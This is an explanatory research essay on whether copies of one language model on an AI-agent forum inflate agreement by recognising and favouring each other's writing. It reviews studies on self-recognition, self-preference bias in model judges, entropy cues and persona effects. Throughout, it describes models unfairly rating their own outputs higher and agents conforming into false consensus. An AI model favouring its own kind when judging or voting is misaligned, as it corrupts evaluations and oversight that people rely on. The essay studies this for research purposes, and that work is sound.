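# Do copies of one language model inflate their own agreement by favouring each other's writing?

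## The question, and what it takes for copies to inflate their own agreement

Some online forums have AI agents as members. An agent here is software built around a large language model. The model reads and writes text, and the software turns some of that text into actions such as posting, commenting and voting. Moltbook, which *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes, is one such forum. The forum in the following example is invented.

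Suppose a forum has a thousand agents, and nine hundred of them run on the same model. One of the nine hundred posts a rule that agents should say where their advice comes from before giving it. Within a day the post has 400 upvotes. Other agents quote it, and a few scold newcomers who break it. What can an observer conclude from the 400 upvotes?

On a human forum, the observer could conclude that many people liked the rule, allowing for some bandwagon voting. The vote total is harder to interpret here because most of the voters run on the same model as the author. Language models can sometimes tell their own writing from other writing, and they often rate their own higher. If the nine hundred agents favour posts that read like their own, some of the rule's votes may reflect that preference rather than the rule's merits. The observer can't tell from the total alone whether this effect is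 large, small or zero.

### One model, many accounts

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's weights, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

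A model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that plans how to make progress, acts with whatever tools it has, observes the outcome, then repeats these three steps. On a forum, acting mostly means writing something or casting a vote. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces the kind of output people associate with planning, without claiming that it has understanding or intent. The same applies to "prefer" and "favour" when the subject is a model.

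A copy is one running instance of a given model. An operator can start thousands of copies from the same weights, and each then works only from the text in front of it, which might include its instructions, its stored notes and the posts it has just read. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what should count as a single mind in such a system, has a thought experiment on this point. Captors run many instances of a character called Chanda at the same time. The instances have the same skills, temperament and values, and none is aware of the others. The paper also points out that simultaneous instances of one persona can hold contradictory beliefs. So copies share whatever the weights fix, and they can differ in anything that depends on the text they receive. (Two models from one developer's line, say a large Qwen and a small one, have different weights. They are relatives, and they are not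 copies.)

Copies of one language model can look different from the outside if they are given different persona prompts, which are instructions that give an agent a character. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) wrote four personas for agents that all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each was a short file covering the agent's core values, the limits on its behaviour, its tone and how often it should post. "Oracle" was to speak rarely but with certainty, "Contrarian" was to argue, and "Explainer" and "Mirror" had gentler instructions. Oracle's posts and comments averaged about nine words, and Explainer's about 261. A reader who hadn't seen the files would have little reason to guess that the agents all ran on the same model.

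Other personas imitate existing accounts. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) build each persona from a real forum agent's display name, the biography it wrote and up to five of its earlier posts, all placed in the instructions the model receives first. The instructions don't include the underlying model's name. Roytburg and Ippolito also observe that researchers studying agent communities usually run every agent on one model, so the lopsided forum in the example is, if anything, more mixed than the usual laboratory version.

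### Recognizing a text and preferring it

A judge is a model used to rate a text or choose between two. Developers use judges heavily because a model can grade far more answers than people can. An agent that decides whether to upvote a post does a similar job, but without a marking scheme.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) distinguishes two things that can happen when the judge and the author are copies of one model. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above text by others. A model's "own" text includes anything that any copy of it wrote, whatever persona that copy had at the time. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in what they call a prosaic sense, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself.

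The researchers show a model two summaries of the same news article, one by that model and one by another model or a person, without revealing who the other author is. One prompt asks which summary is better, and a separate prompt asks which one the model wrote. Because models often favour an option for its position, the researchers ask each question twice, with the order swapped, and average the results. The model's answers to the two questions can differ.

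A model can show self-preference without self-recognition, or the reverse. Suppose training has given a model a habit of writing in short numbered points and has also led it to rate numbered points as clear. It picks its own summary over a rival's flowing paragraph, but when asked which of the two it wrote, it does no better than chance. It would presumably favour a person who wrote in numbered points just as much. Another model might reliably identify its own solution to a sum by the phrasing, then notice an arithmetic slip in it and give the other solution the higher mark. Similarly, many people recognise a recording of their own voice at once and dislike it.

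A model that writes better summaries than its rivals should prefer its own, and that preference should not be called a bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes self-preference bias as the tendency of models to favour their own responses when they serve as judges, which would include this case. Panickssery and colleagues call a preference biased only when human readers consider the texts equally good. Similarly, some of the forum votes for the rule may have been cast because the post was clear and the rule sensible.

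### Three sources of agreement

Copies can agree without favouring their own writing. The simplest explanation is a shared prior, a leaning that all copies have before they read one another. If each of the nine hundred agents were asked privately about the rule on sources, with no author's name or vote count, many may approve of it because the same training process shaped all their answers.

Reid and colleagues describe this as the structural pathway to "false consensus", in which a group of agents settles on a shared wrong conclusion. Designers often have several agents vote because they expect agreement to make an answer more likely to be right. That holds only if the agents' errors are more or less independent, but agents on one model tend to make the same errors. Because the forum's four hundred votes come from a shared prior, they are closer to one opinion counted four hundred times.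 This is a serious reason to discount the total, but it would apply even if the agents did not favour each other's writing.

An agent conforms when it changes its answer towards what its peers say, whoever the peers are. For example, an agent that would otherwise have passed over the rule sees that it has 200 upvotes and adds another. Reid and colleagues call this the dynamic pathway. They trace it to developers training models to be agreeable to users, which can also make the models ready to go along with other agents.

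In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) ask whether peers influence a model only through what they say or also through who they are. Their design suggests a way to separate conformity from favour. They compare a model's response to a unanimous majority with no group label against its response to a majority from its own group. Giving way to the unlabelled majority is conformity. If the model gives way more often to its own group, only the difference counts as favour.

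The remaining source of agreement is favouritism towards one's own model. An agent upvotes a rule that it would not have upvoted if the same rule had appeared in a different model's wording or under a different model's name.

Amplification is the part of the observed agreement that would vanish if agents could not favour text or peers of their own model. It equals *V* − *V*₀, where *V* is the number of votes on the actual forum and *V*₀ is the number on a hypothetical forum with the same agents, rule and starting conditions but without this favouritism.

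A twin forum is needed because counting only the biased votes misses the further votes they bring in. Suppose, in another invented example, that 250 of the 400 voters would have approved of the rule in private, 130 followed the tally, and 20 voted for it only because it read like their own writing. Some of the 130 followed a tally that those 20 had pushed up, and others saw the post only because the extra votes kept it near the top of the page. Without the favour, the count might have stopped at 340. The amplification would then be 60 votes, or 15 per cent of the total, made up of the 20 biased votes and 40 from agents that were merely conforming.

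If the post would also have reached 400 votes on the twin forum, the amplification is zero, no matter how uniform the population is or how suspicious the total looks.

### The chain from a cue to a norm

For favour among copies to help turn a post into a norm of the community, five things have to happen:

1. A cue of common authorship reaches the agent that reads the post.
2. The cue leads that agent to rate the post higher.
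3. The higher rating produces an upvote or a citation that the post would not otherwise have received.
4. The extra votes or citations put the post in front of more agents.
5. More agents adopt the rule, in the sense that they take it over as their own.

The cue may be in the writing itself, such as a turn of phrase, frequent use of lists or a typical way of opening, or it may be a visible label naming the author's model or group. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies labels that give an agent's model family, and distinguishes them from response ownership, where an agent in a debate can see which earlier answer was its own. Ownership matters little on a forum, since an agent that favours its own past posts can add at most one vote to each, so vote totals change much only if agents favour posts by other copies.

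The reader can respond to the cue without knowing that it marks a copy's writing. The model that prefers numbered points favours its copies' posts without identifying any of them. But the copies' posts must differ in some way from everyone else's for this to happen, and a strong persona prompt might well remove that difference.

The strengths of the early links multiply. Suppose 800 copies come across the rule. The cue reaches half of them, it raises the rating for one in five of those, and one in four of the raised ratings leads to a vote that would not otherwise be cast. That makes 800 × ½ × ⅕ × ¼ = 20 extra votes, the figure in the example above. If any of the three fractions were zero, there would be no extra votes.

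If any link breaks, the favour never affects how the community behaves. Some ordinary features of a forum could break one. If the agents upvote nearly everything they read, a higher rating can rarely produce an extra vote. If every post comes from the same model with equally strong cues, favour lifts all posts equally and none gains on another, although the raw totals may still rise.

Exposure depends on how the forum sorts its posts. The simulated platform that Roytburg and Ippolito built ranks them by a mix of comment count and recency, so a post that attracts comments becomes more visible and can attract more. If a forum listed posts strictly by time, the 20 extra votes would still count towards the total and could sway agents that look at it, but they would not bring in any new readers.

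Adoption is the hardest of the five to infer from a vote count. An agent can adopt a peer's vote, answer, phrase or norm, which are very different things. Upvoting takes an agent almost no effort, and an agent that has upvoted the rule about sources may still give advice without sources.

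## How a model recognizes its own writing

Models write differently from one another, so the wording of a post could reveal which model wrote it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), in a survey of earlier work, reports that purpose-built programs can match a text to its source model with high accuracy. It describes whether a model can recognize its own text as "contested". Two of the studies it lists found better-than-chance recognition, and a third tested ten models, which mostly failed.

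### Two texts or one

In the pairwise format, the model chooses between two texts, as in the summary test above. In the individual format, it sees one text and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it. A model that guesses will score 50 per cent on pairs. On single texts, the score a model can get without recognizing anything depends on what share of the texts are its own, and this accounts for part of the dispute.

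When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries in their pairwise tests, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58 per cent and Llama 2 in 89 per cent, so Llama 2 was mostly choosing by position.

Averaging over both orders removes this habit from the score. Suppose a model gives its own summary a probability of 0.9 when that summary comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The first result alone would look like confident recognition, and the second like a fairly confident mistake. The average is 0.6, whereas a habit of choosing the first option would by itself give an average of 0.5. The model therefore has a slight preference for its own text as well as a strong habit of choosing the first option.

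### Tests that disagree

In 2024 experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 told its own summaries from those of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people with 73.5 per cent accuracy, using simple prompts and no special training. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 at all, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's.

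Accuracy fell for every model when the researchers showed one summary at a time, and only GPT-4 still did noticeably better than chance. GPT-4 rarely answered "yes" when asked whether it had written a summary, even when it had, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered "yes" too often. GPT-4 could still score well because the researchers compared its confidence on different texts. Suppose a model gives a 5 per cent probability to having written its own summary and 2 per cent to having written someone else's. It would answer "no" to both, but the results would record 5 ÷ (5 + 2), or about 71 per cent.

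After extra training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both recognized their own summaries with over 90 per cent accuracy, a large improvement. The summaries must therefore have contained enough information to identify their author, and the models were using only some of it before the extra training.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that they mostly failed to recognize their own writing. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words, on prompts for creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged whether it had written each of the 1,000 texts at each length. A model that always answered "no" would be right 90 per cent of the time, because only a tenth of the texts were its own. The ten models averaged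 82.1 per cent accuracy on the short texts and 72.3 per cent on the long ones.

In another task, the models chose the author of each text from a list of all ten names. They were right between 10 and 11 per cent of the time, and random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0 per cent of their answers on short texts and 97.7 per cent on long ones, although GPT and Claude models had written only 40 per cent of the texts. Only five of the ten models ever named themselves on the short texts, and only four did on the long ones.

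A score below 90 per cent on the yes/no task doesn't show that a model can't recognize its own writing. A model that said "yes" to 80 per cent of its own texts and 20 per cent of everyone else's would be recognizing itself fairly well, but would score only 80 per cent. Bai and colleagues also report F1, which combines how many of its own texts a model identifies with how often its "yes" is correct. The hypothetical model would have an F1 of 44 per cent, while all ten real models stayed below 30.

 

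That rules out strong recognition but not weak recognition, since a model that answered "yes" to half of its own texts and a quarter of the others would have an F1 of 27 per cent.

The naming task also requires a model to know its own name, which a forum reader doesn't need to know. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake option because OpenAI hadn't released it yet. GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in half the trials that asked who it was. In another trace, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because it thought it unwise to claim authorship without being sure. Bai and colleagues add that developers may have deliberately trained commercial models not to recognize themselves. A refusal to claim a text is therefore poor evidence that the model can't detect anything familiar in it.

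St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 21 models on both pairs and single texts, and attributed much of the disagreement between studies to how each one set up the task. They gave a model's own texts and other models' texts equal weight, so always answering "no" scores 50 per cent. On pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 80 per cent or more on all four kinds of text, which included code and summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored below chance on several. On single texts, most models scored much closer to 50 per cent.

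Models also tend to claim as their own whichever text they consider better. St. Amand and colleagues found that a model's accuracy approaches 100 per cent against much weaker authors and drops below chance against stronger ones. This tendency would explain why Llama 2 did so badly against GPT-4. It also fits the reasoning Bai and colleagues recorded, in which models associated good writing with GPT, Claude and Gemini.

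To separate recognition from this habit, St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would recognize its own writing against that of an author with the same rating on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The table gives some of their estimates in per cent, where 50 is chance. Qwen and Opus ran without extended reasoning.

| Model | Choosing between two texts | Judging one text |
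|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2 | 61.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.2 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0 | 45.9 |
| Average of all estimates | 59.9 | 54.0 |

Some recognition remains after the adjustment, but it is modest on average and varies a lot between models. Qwen's drop from 78.4 to 51.4 shows that a good score in one format is weak evidence of a good score in the other. The adjustment is rough because two models with the same Arena rating can differ in quality on a particular task, and because the researchers didn't control for text length.

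The newest models in that study date from 2025. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) covers later ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but it is about authorship attribution in general. A model that can name the author of a text may well be able to recognize its own writing. But it could also be good at identifying every author except itself, so attribution scores can't replace a direct test of self-recognition.

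Stronger models may not be better at recognizing their own writing. St. Amand and colleagues found that higher-rated models had higher pairwise accuracy, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.80 depending on the kind of text. But when they kept only pairs of models with nearly equal ratings, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. Much of the apparent improvement may come from stronger models claiming the better text, which they usually wrote.

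### A direction inside Llama 3

Right and wrong answers don't reveal how a model arrives at them. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked inside a small model whose weights are public. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the work on summaries.)

The researchers first checked for easy clues and found that Llama was using length to choose, since its texts were longer than the human ones in three of the four datasets. After they trimmed all texts to the same length, Llama could still tell its own texts from human ones, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell them from other chat models' texts. It was recognizing something closer to chat-model writing in general than to its own writing.

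When shown one text at a time, the chat model distinguished its own writing from human writing with an accuracy of 52.3 to 65.8 per cent, depending on the dataset, and the lowest figure was indistinguishable from chance. The base model, the version before chat training, scored 48.5 to 50.3 per cent. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model probably learned its own style during chat training. St. Amand and colleagues found further evidence that such recognition is a learned association. They trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify a Qwen model's text as its own, and it made the same error in test formats that the training hadn't included.

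As a model reads, each layer of its network represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Ackerman and Panickssery collected texts that Llama had correctly identified as its own or as human-written. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the human average from Llama's. The result is a direction, a pattern of numbers that researchers can add to the activations or remove from them while the model runs.

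Adding the direction around layer 16 made the model claim to have written almost any text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written almost any text. In one example, Llama normally attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with the direction added, it answered that it had written the report.

Adding a pattern can change a model's answer even if the model never uses that pattern on its own, so the researchers also tested the effect of removing the direction. The model then claimed to have written under 30 per cent of the texts, down from about half, while its answers on unrelated tasks didn't change. This is good evidence that the direction normally contributes to the judgement, though the model still claimed some texts without it. The researchers also added the direction only to the activations for the text being judged, not to those for the answer,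 and this was enough to change which texts the model claimed.

The texts that activate the direction most strongly are cheerful and conversational, while those with the most negative activations contain unpleasantness or technical jargon. The direction therefore responds to the default assistant voice, which is how a trained chat model writes when nobody gives it a persona.

Ackerman and Panickssery found only weak and inconsistent correlations, at most 0.16, between Llama's choices and perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for it, so Llama could have used perplexity as a simpler clue. In most comparisons, it would have done better by picking the text with the lower perplexity.

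### The drop in entropy

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads those probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ

Here *p*ᵥ is the probability of token *v*, and the sum runs over all tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If one token has a probability of 1, the entropy is 0. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats, and four give 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97 per cent and three others have 1 per cent each, the entropy is only 0.17 nats.

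Entropy describes a model's uncertainty before the next token appears, while perplexity depends on how improbable the tokens that did appear were. If a model assigns nearly all the probability to one word and a different word appears, entropy at that point is low, but the improbable word raises the text's perplexity.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, answer the same 20 prompts. Each model then read all five sets of answers while the researchers measured its entropy. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. If one set of answers had just been easier for any model to predict, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on that set.

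The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. It also depended on training. G. and Lindsey followed OLMo-3 32B through its training stages and found essentially no effect in the base version. After the first stage of chat training, the model had lower entropy on its own text only when that text was in the assistant's turn of a conversation. When the same text was in a user's message, entropy was higher than for other models' text. After a later stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers, entropy was lower on its own text in any position. An agent reads forum posts as outside material, so a model without that later stage might not have lower entropy on a copy's post.

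Low entropy doesn't necessarily lead a model to say that it wrote something. In a separate test of such explicit reports, G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but planted the words "Haggis is" at the start of its answer. When they asked afterwards, the model could often report that someone had planted the opening. They then replaced its stored representation of the question with one from a question that asked for haggis. Before the replacement, the probability of reporting a planted opening ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. Afterwards, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

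The model seems to compare the answer with what it was going to say. When G. and Lindsey replaced only the part of the activations that represents entropy and surprise, the model's reports did not change. Replacing the remaining part reproduced the whole effect. They suggest that a model's explicit report and its drop in entropy use different mechanisms, which may explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found so little connection with perplexity.

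*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise proposes a check against earlier intentions as a possible basis for self-recognition. Such a check would be of limited use between copies, because an agent that comes across another copy's post about haggis never planned to write about haggis. It might have formed a similar plan if it had seen the same question first, but many posts don't answer a question. The entropy signal doesn't require the reader to have made a plan, so it is the better candidate for a cue that works between copies. However, G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and didn't test agents whose input mixes their own text with documents and other people's messages.

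### Pirates and librarians

Copies don't all write in the default assistant voice. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested how persona prompts affect self-recognition in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, using prompts of the form "You are a pirate". It then read the summaries, both under each persona and with no persona, and answered whether the author was "Me" or someone else. The results form a matrix with a row for each reader and a column for each writer. The table shows some of its cells, along with the default assistant's result on its own summaries.

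| Reader | Writer | Probability of answering "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | Default assistant | 0.85–0.88 |
| Default assistant | Librarian | 0.89 |
| Default assistant | Pirate | 0.05 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.97 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.30 |
| Dragon | Poet | 0.96 |
| Poet | Dragon | 0.18 |

The same model wrote and read every summary in the table, but the default assistant claims the librarian's text as often as its own and almost always rejects the pirate's. Across the table, the personas fall into two groups, with the assistant, librarian, professor, robot and philosopher in one and the pirate, dragon, samurai and Shakespeare in the other. Personas often claim text from their own group and almost never claim text from the other.

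The default assistant also answers "Me" for text it didn't write. It did so about as confidently as for its own text when shown summaries by the base model or a set that G. labels "instruct-off-policy", which is roughly chat-style text not sampled from the model. It didn't answer "Me" for human summaries or famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence. The famous passages are very easy for the model to predict, so low entropy alone can't explain why it answers "Me".

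The difference between two entropies predicts well how often the default assistant claims a persona's text as its own. G. subtracts the persona's entropy on the text from the assistant's entropy on the same text. The larger the difference, the less often the assistant claims the text, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 personas. The same formula fails for a reader such as the pirate. The assistant's entropy on the text minus the pirate's works better in that case.

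Suppose, using invented values, that the default assistant has an entropy of 1.4 nats on a dragon's summary and the pirate has 0.9. The pirate's advantage is 0.5, and it tends to claim the summary as its own. If the assistant has an entropy of 0.6 on a librarian's summary and the pirate has 0.8, the advantage is negative and the pirate tends to reject the summary. On this account, the pirate's answer depends on whether the text sounds more like a pirate than like an assistant, so the pirate can claim a dragon's text. The pirate and the dragon can also differ in how often they claim each other's writing, as they do, because each has its own entropy on the other's text.

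G. tried replacing the assistant with other personas as the standard of comparison. For seven of the eight most distinctive readers, the assistant ranked among the best three of 23 candidates. But the evidence is correlational and comes from one model, with 30 short summaries per persona. For readers left out of the fitting, the entropy rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual answers, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

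When a model playing a persona denies writing a text, it may also be answering as the character. For example, a model playing a pirate may deny writing a summary by a copy playing a librarian because the pirate didn't write it. The model could still be processing the text differently because a copy wrote it. G. and Lindsey found a sign of this when they gave all five of their models the same pirate prompt. Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text, so the shared persona hadn't hidden which model wrote each text.

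On the forum with nine hundred copies, a post in the default assistant voice could seem familiar to agents with librarian-like personas and foreign to those with pirate or dragon personas. A post by an outside model in the same voice might seem just as familiar. If agents favour what they would explicitly claim as their own, they would miss many copies' posts and favour some by other models. If favour depends on the entropy signal, it could follow the underlying model more closely, even among copies with pirate personas. The recognition tests don't show which of the two, if either, affects how an agent rates a post.

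## How much a model favours its own writing at equal quality

In the summary tests by Panickssery and colleagues, a model's preference score is the average probability it gives to its own summary when choosing the better of two, so 0.5 means no preference.

GPT-4's self-preference score was 0.705 on XSUM, a dataset with one-sentence summaries, and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail, where each summary is a short list of highlights. GPT-3.5 scored 0.582 on XSUM but 0.431 on CNN/DailyMail, where it tended to prefer other authors' highlights. Llama 2 scored 0.511 on XSUM and 0.505 on CNN/DailyMail, but the second score is almost no evidence of what it prefers, because it reversed its choice in nearly every pair when the order changed. GPT-4 was much more consistent on CNN/DailyMail, choosing its own highlights in both orders for 87.7 per cent of pairs and the other author's in both orders for 3.4 per cent.

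GPT-4 may simply have written better highlights than GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and the journalists. Panickssery and colleagues had no quality rating for each summary, but they offer some indirect evidence of bias. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries 0.8 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.4 against GPT-4's. If both models judged quality the same way, the two scores would add up to 1, but here they add up to 1.2. In the experiment, the scores of every pair of models added up to more than 1, so for some articles both models in a pair preferred their own summaries. If one summary is better, one of the two models is wrong, but we can't tell which from the sum.

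### Training a model to recognize itself

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models prefer their own texts *because* they recognize them. They took the versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 that they had trained in recognition and asked each model which summaries it preferred. The table shows some of the results for GPT-3.5, including two runs in which the training was unrelated to authorship.

| Extra training for GPT-3.5 | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
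|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, on XSUM | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Recognition, on CNN | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Picking the longer summary, on CNN | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Picking the summary with more vowels, on CNN | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

Preference rose almost exactly in line with recognition, even on the dataset that the training hadn't used, but this pattern held mostly for GPT-3.5. Panickssery and colleagues report 90 per cent recognition for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, yet in their full results Llama 2 scored only 0.454 when trained and tested on XSUM, and 0.592 on CNN/DailyMail.

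The causation could run the other way, with a model claiming a summary as its own because the summary is good. If the extra training had improved the models' writing, that might have raised both scores. Panickssery and colleagues therefore had judges compare summaries by the trained models with summaries by the originals. The judges slightly preferred the originals' summaries, giving the new ones an average score of 0.46, so better writing doesn't explain the rise. This average excludes some runs in which the training had damaged the model so badly that its summaries consisted of the characters "1" and "2". An untrained model could still claim a text because it considers the text good, and St. Amand and colleagues found that models often do.

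The researchers included the length and vowel runs to check whether any extra training would produce the pattern. They also trained models on readability, on always answering "1" and on answering at random. All of these models fell on the same line as those trained on recognition. When training on length lowered GPT-3.5's recognition of its own highlights to 0.169, its preference for them fell to 0.188.

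Panickssery and colleagues count this as evidence of a link between self-recognition and self-preference, but it could also result from the similarity of their prompts. The prompts for recognition, preference and length are nearly identical. Each contains an article and two summaries, and the model has to answer "1" or "2". A model trained to pick the longer summary may keep doing so whatever the question is, which would make its recognition and preference scores match. Training on recognition could affect answers to the preference question in the same way, and the result would then be little evidence of why a model without that training prefers its own text.

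There is some evidence from before the training, when GPT-3.5's confidence in recognizing an XSUM summary as its own correlated moderately with its confidence in preferring that summary. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.41. The same correlation would appear if the model claimed summaries as its own because it liked them.

The researchers describe their evidence for causation as initial. They can rule out only the confounders they think of, and some candidates may not be confounders at all. If a model recognizes its own text by its wordiness, then training it to notice wordiness should raise both recognition and preference, as the recognition account predicts. Their hypothesis is also that a model shows more preference as its ability to recognize its own text improves, which could be true even if the model doesn't prefer a *particular*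 summary because it recognized that summary. To test whether recognizing a text leads the model to prefer it, they suggest paraphrasing the model's texts until it can't recognize them and checking whether the preference goes away.

### When the model's answer is better

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with checkable answers to distinguish deserved self-preference from undeserved. Eleven judge models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from very small models to GPT-4o. The questions were the 500 maths problems in MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge from MMLU, and the programming tasks in MBPP+. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

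Models that answered more questions correctly also chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three sets. Most of this preference was justified. The table gives percentages for some of the judges on the maths problems. The last two columns cover only problems where exactly one of the two answers was right.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Its own picks that were right | Chose its own answer when it was wrong |
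|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.2 | 97.3 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3 | 96.6 | 34.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.5 | 81.2 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 76.1 | 29.5 |

Qwen2.5 72B usually picks its own answer even when that answer is wrong, but a strong model rarely makes this mistake because it is rarely wrong. Suppose that on 100 such problems it is right 96 times and wrong 4 times, and that it picks its own answer on 95 of the 96 and on 3 of the 4. Then 95 of the 98 answers of its own that it picks are right, about 97 per cent, even though it also picks three of its four wrong answers.

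The last column measures unearned self-preference, which Chen and colleagues found tended to be higher for better models, most clearly on maths and MMLU. They see this as a safety problem because capable judges could dismiss correct answers from other models. But the column averages over the seven rivals with equal weight, and a model that is good at maths seldom gets a problem wrong that a very weak rival gets right, so some of the figures behind the 86.2 probably rest on a handful of problems. A more serious weakness is that the judge got every problem in the column wrong, and a model that can't solve a problem may not be able to mark it either, whoever wrote the answers.

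### Text that is easy to predict

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, explain self-preference by familiarity. On their account, a judge likes text that has low perplexity for it, and its own text usually does. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is

*PPL* = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* just before reading it. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. If every token had a probability of one tenth, it would be 10. A model writes by choosing tokens that it considers likely, which is why its own writing tends to score low.

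*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found significant self-preference in GPT-4 and found that model judges rated low-perplexity (more predictable) answers more highly than human evaluators did. The comparison with people matters because predictable text may also be clearer, and if human readers liked it just as much, the judges would only be rewarding clarity.

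On this account, the judge doesn't need to recognize its own writing, and it would not favour its own text over another author's if the two were equally easy to predict. Copies' posts on the forum would have an advantage only to the extent that their perplexity was lower than that of other posts.

The recognition and familiarity accounts could both be partly true. Ackerman and Panickssery found hardly any connection between perplexity and which texts Llama labelled as its own, so if perplexity drives preference, a model could easily prefer texts that it doesn't label as its own. One could test whether perplexity drives preference by pairing a model's text with another author's text of equal quality and perplexity. Any remaining preference would need an explanation other than quality or perplexity.

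### Another model's wrong answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem with Chen and colleagues' last column. A judge that chooses its own wrong answer may be favouring itself, or it may just be bad at marking that question. The paper compares the second case to a student who picks wrong options in a multiple-choice exam because they don't know the subject.

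They begin by splitting bias into two parts. The judge compares its own answer with a rival's, and *s* is the probability that it votes for its own. An outside standard, such as an answer key, determines which answer is really better. Then:

- *Acc* is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better.
- *LSP*, for legitimate self-preference, is the average of *s* over those comparisons.
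- *ILSP*, for illegitimate self-preference, is the average of *s* over the comparisons in which the judge's own answer is worse. This is unearned self-preference.

A perfect judge would give its own answer a probability of 1 whenever it was better and 0 whenever it was worse, so its average vote for itself would equal *Acc*. A real judge's average vote for itself is *Acc* · *LSP* + (1 − *Acc*) · *ILSP*. Bias is the real average minus the perfect one, and rearranging gives

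*Bias* = (1 − *Acc*) · *ILSP* − *Acc* · (1 − *LSP*)

The part before the minus sign measures how much the judge overrates its own writing, and the part after it measures how much the judge underrates it.

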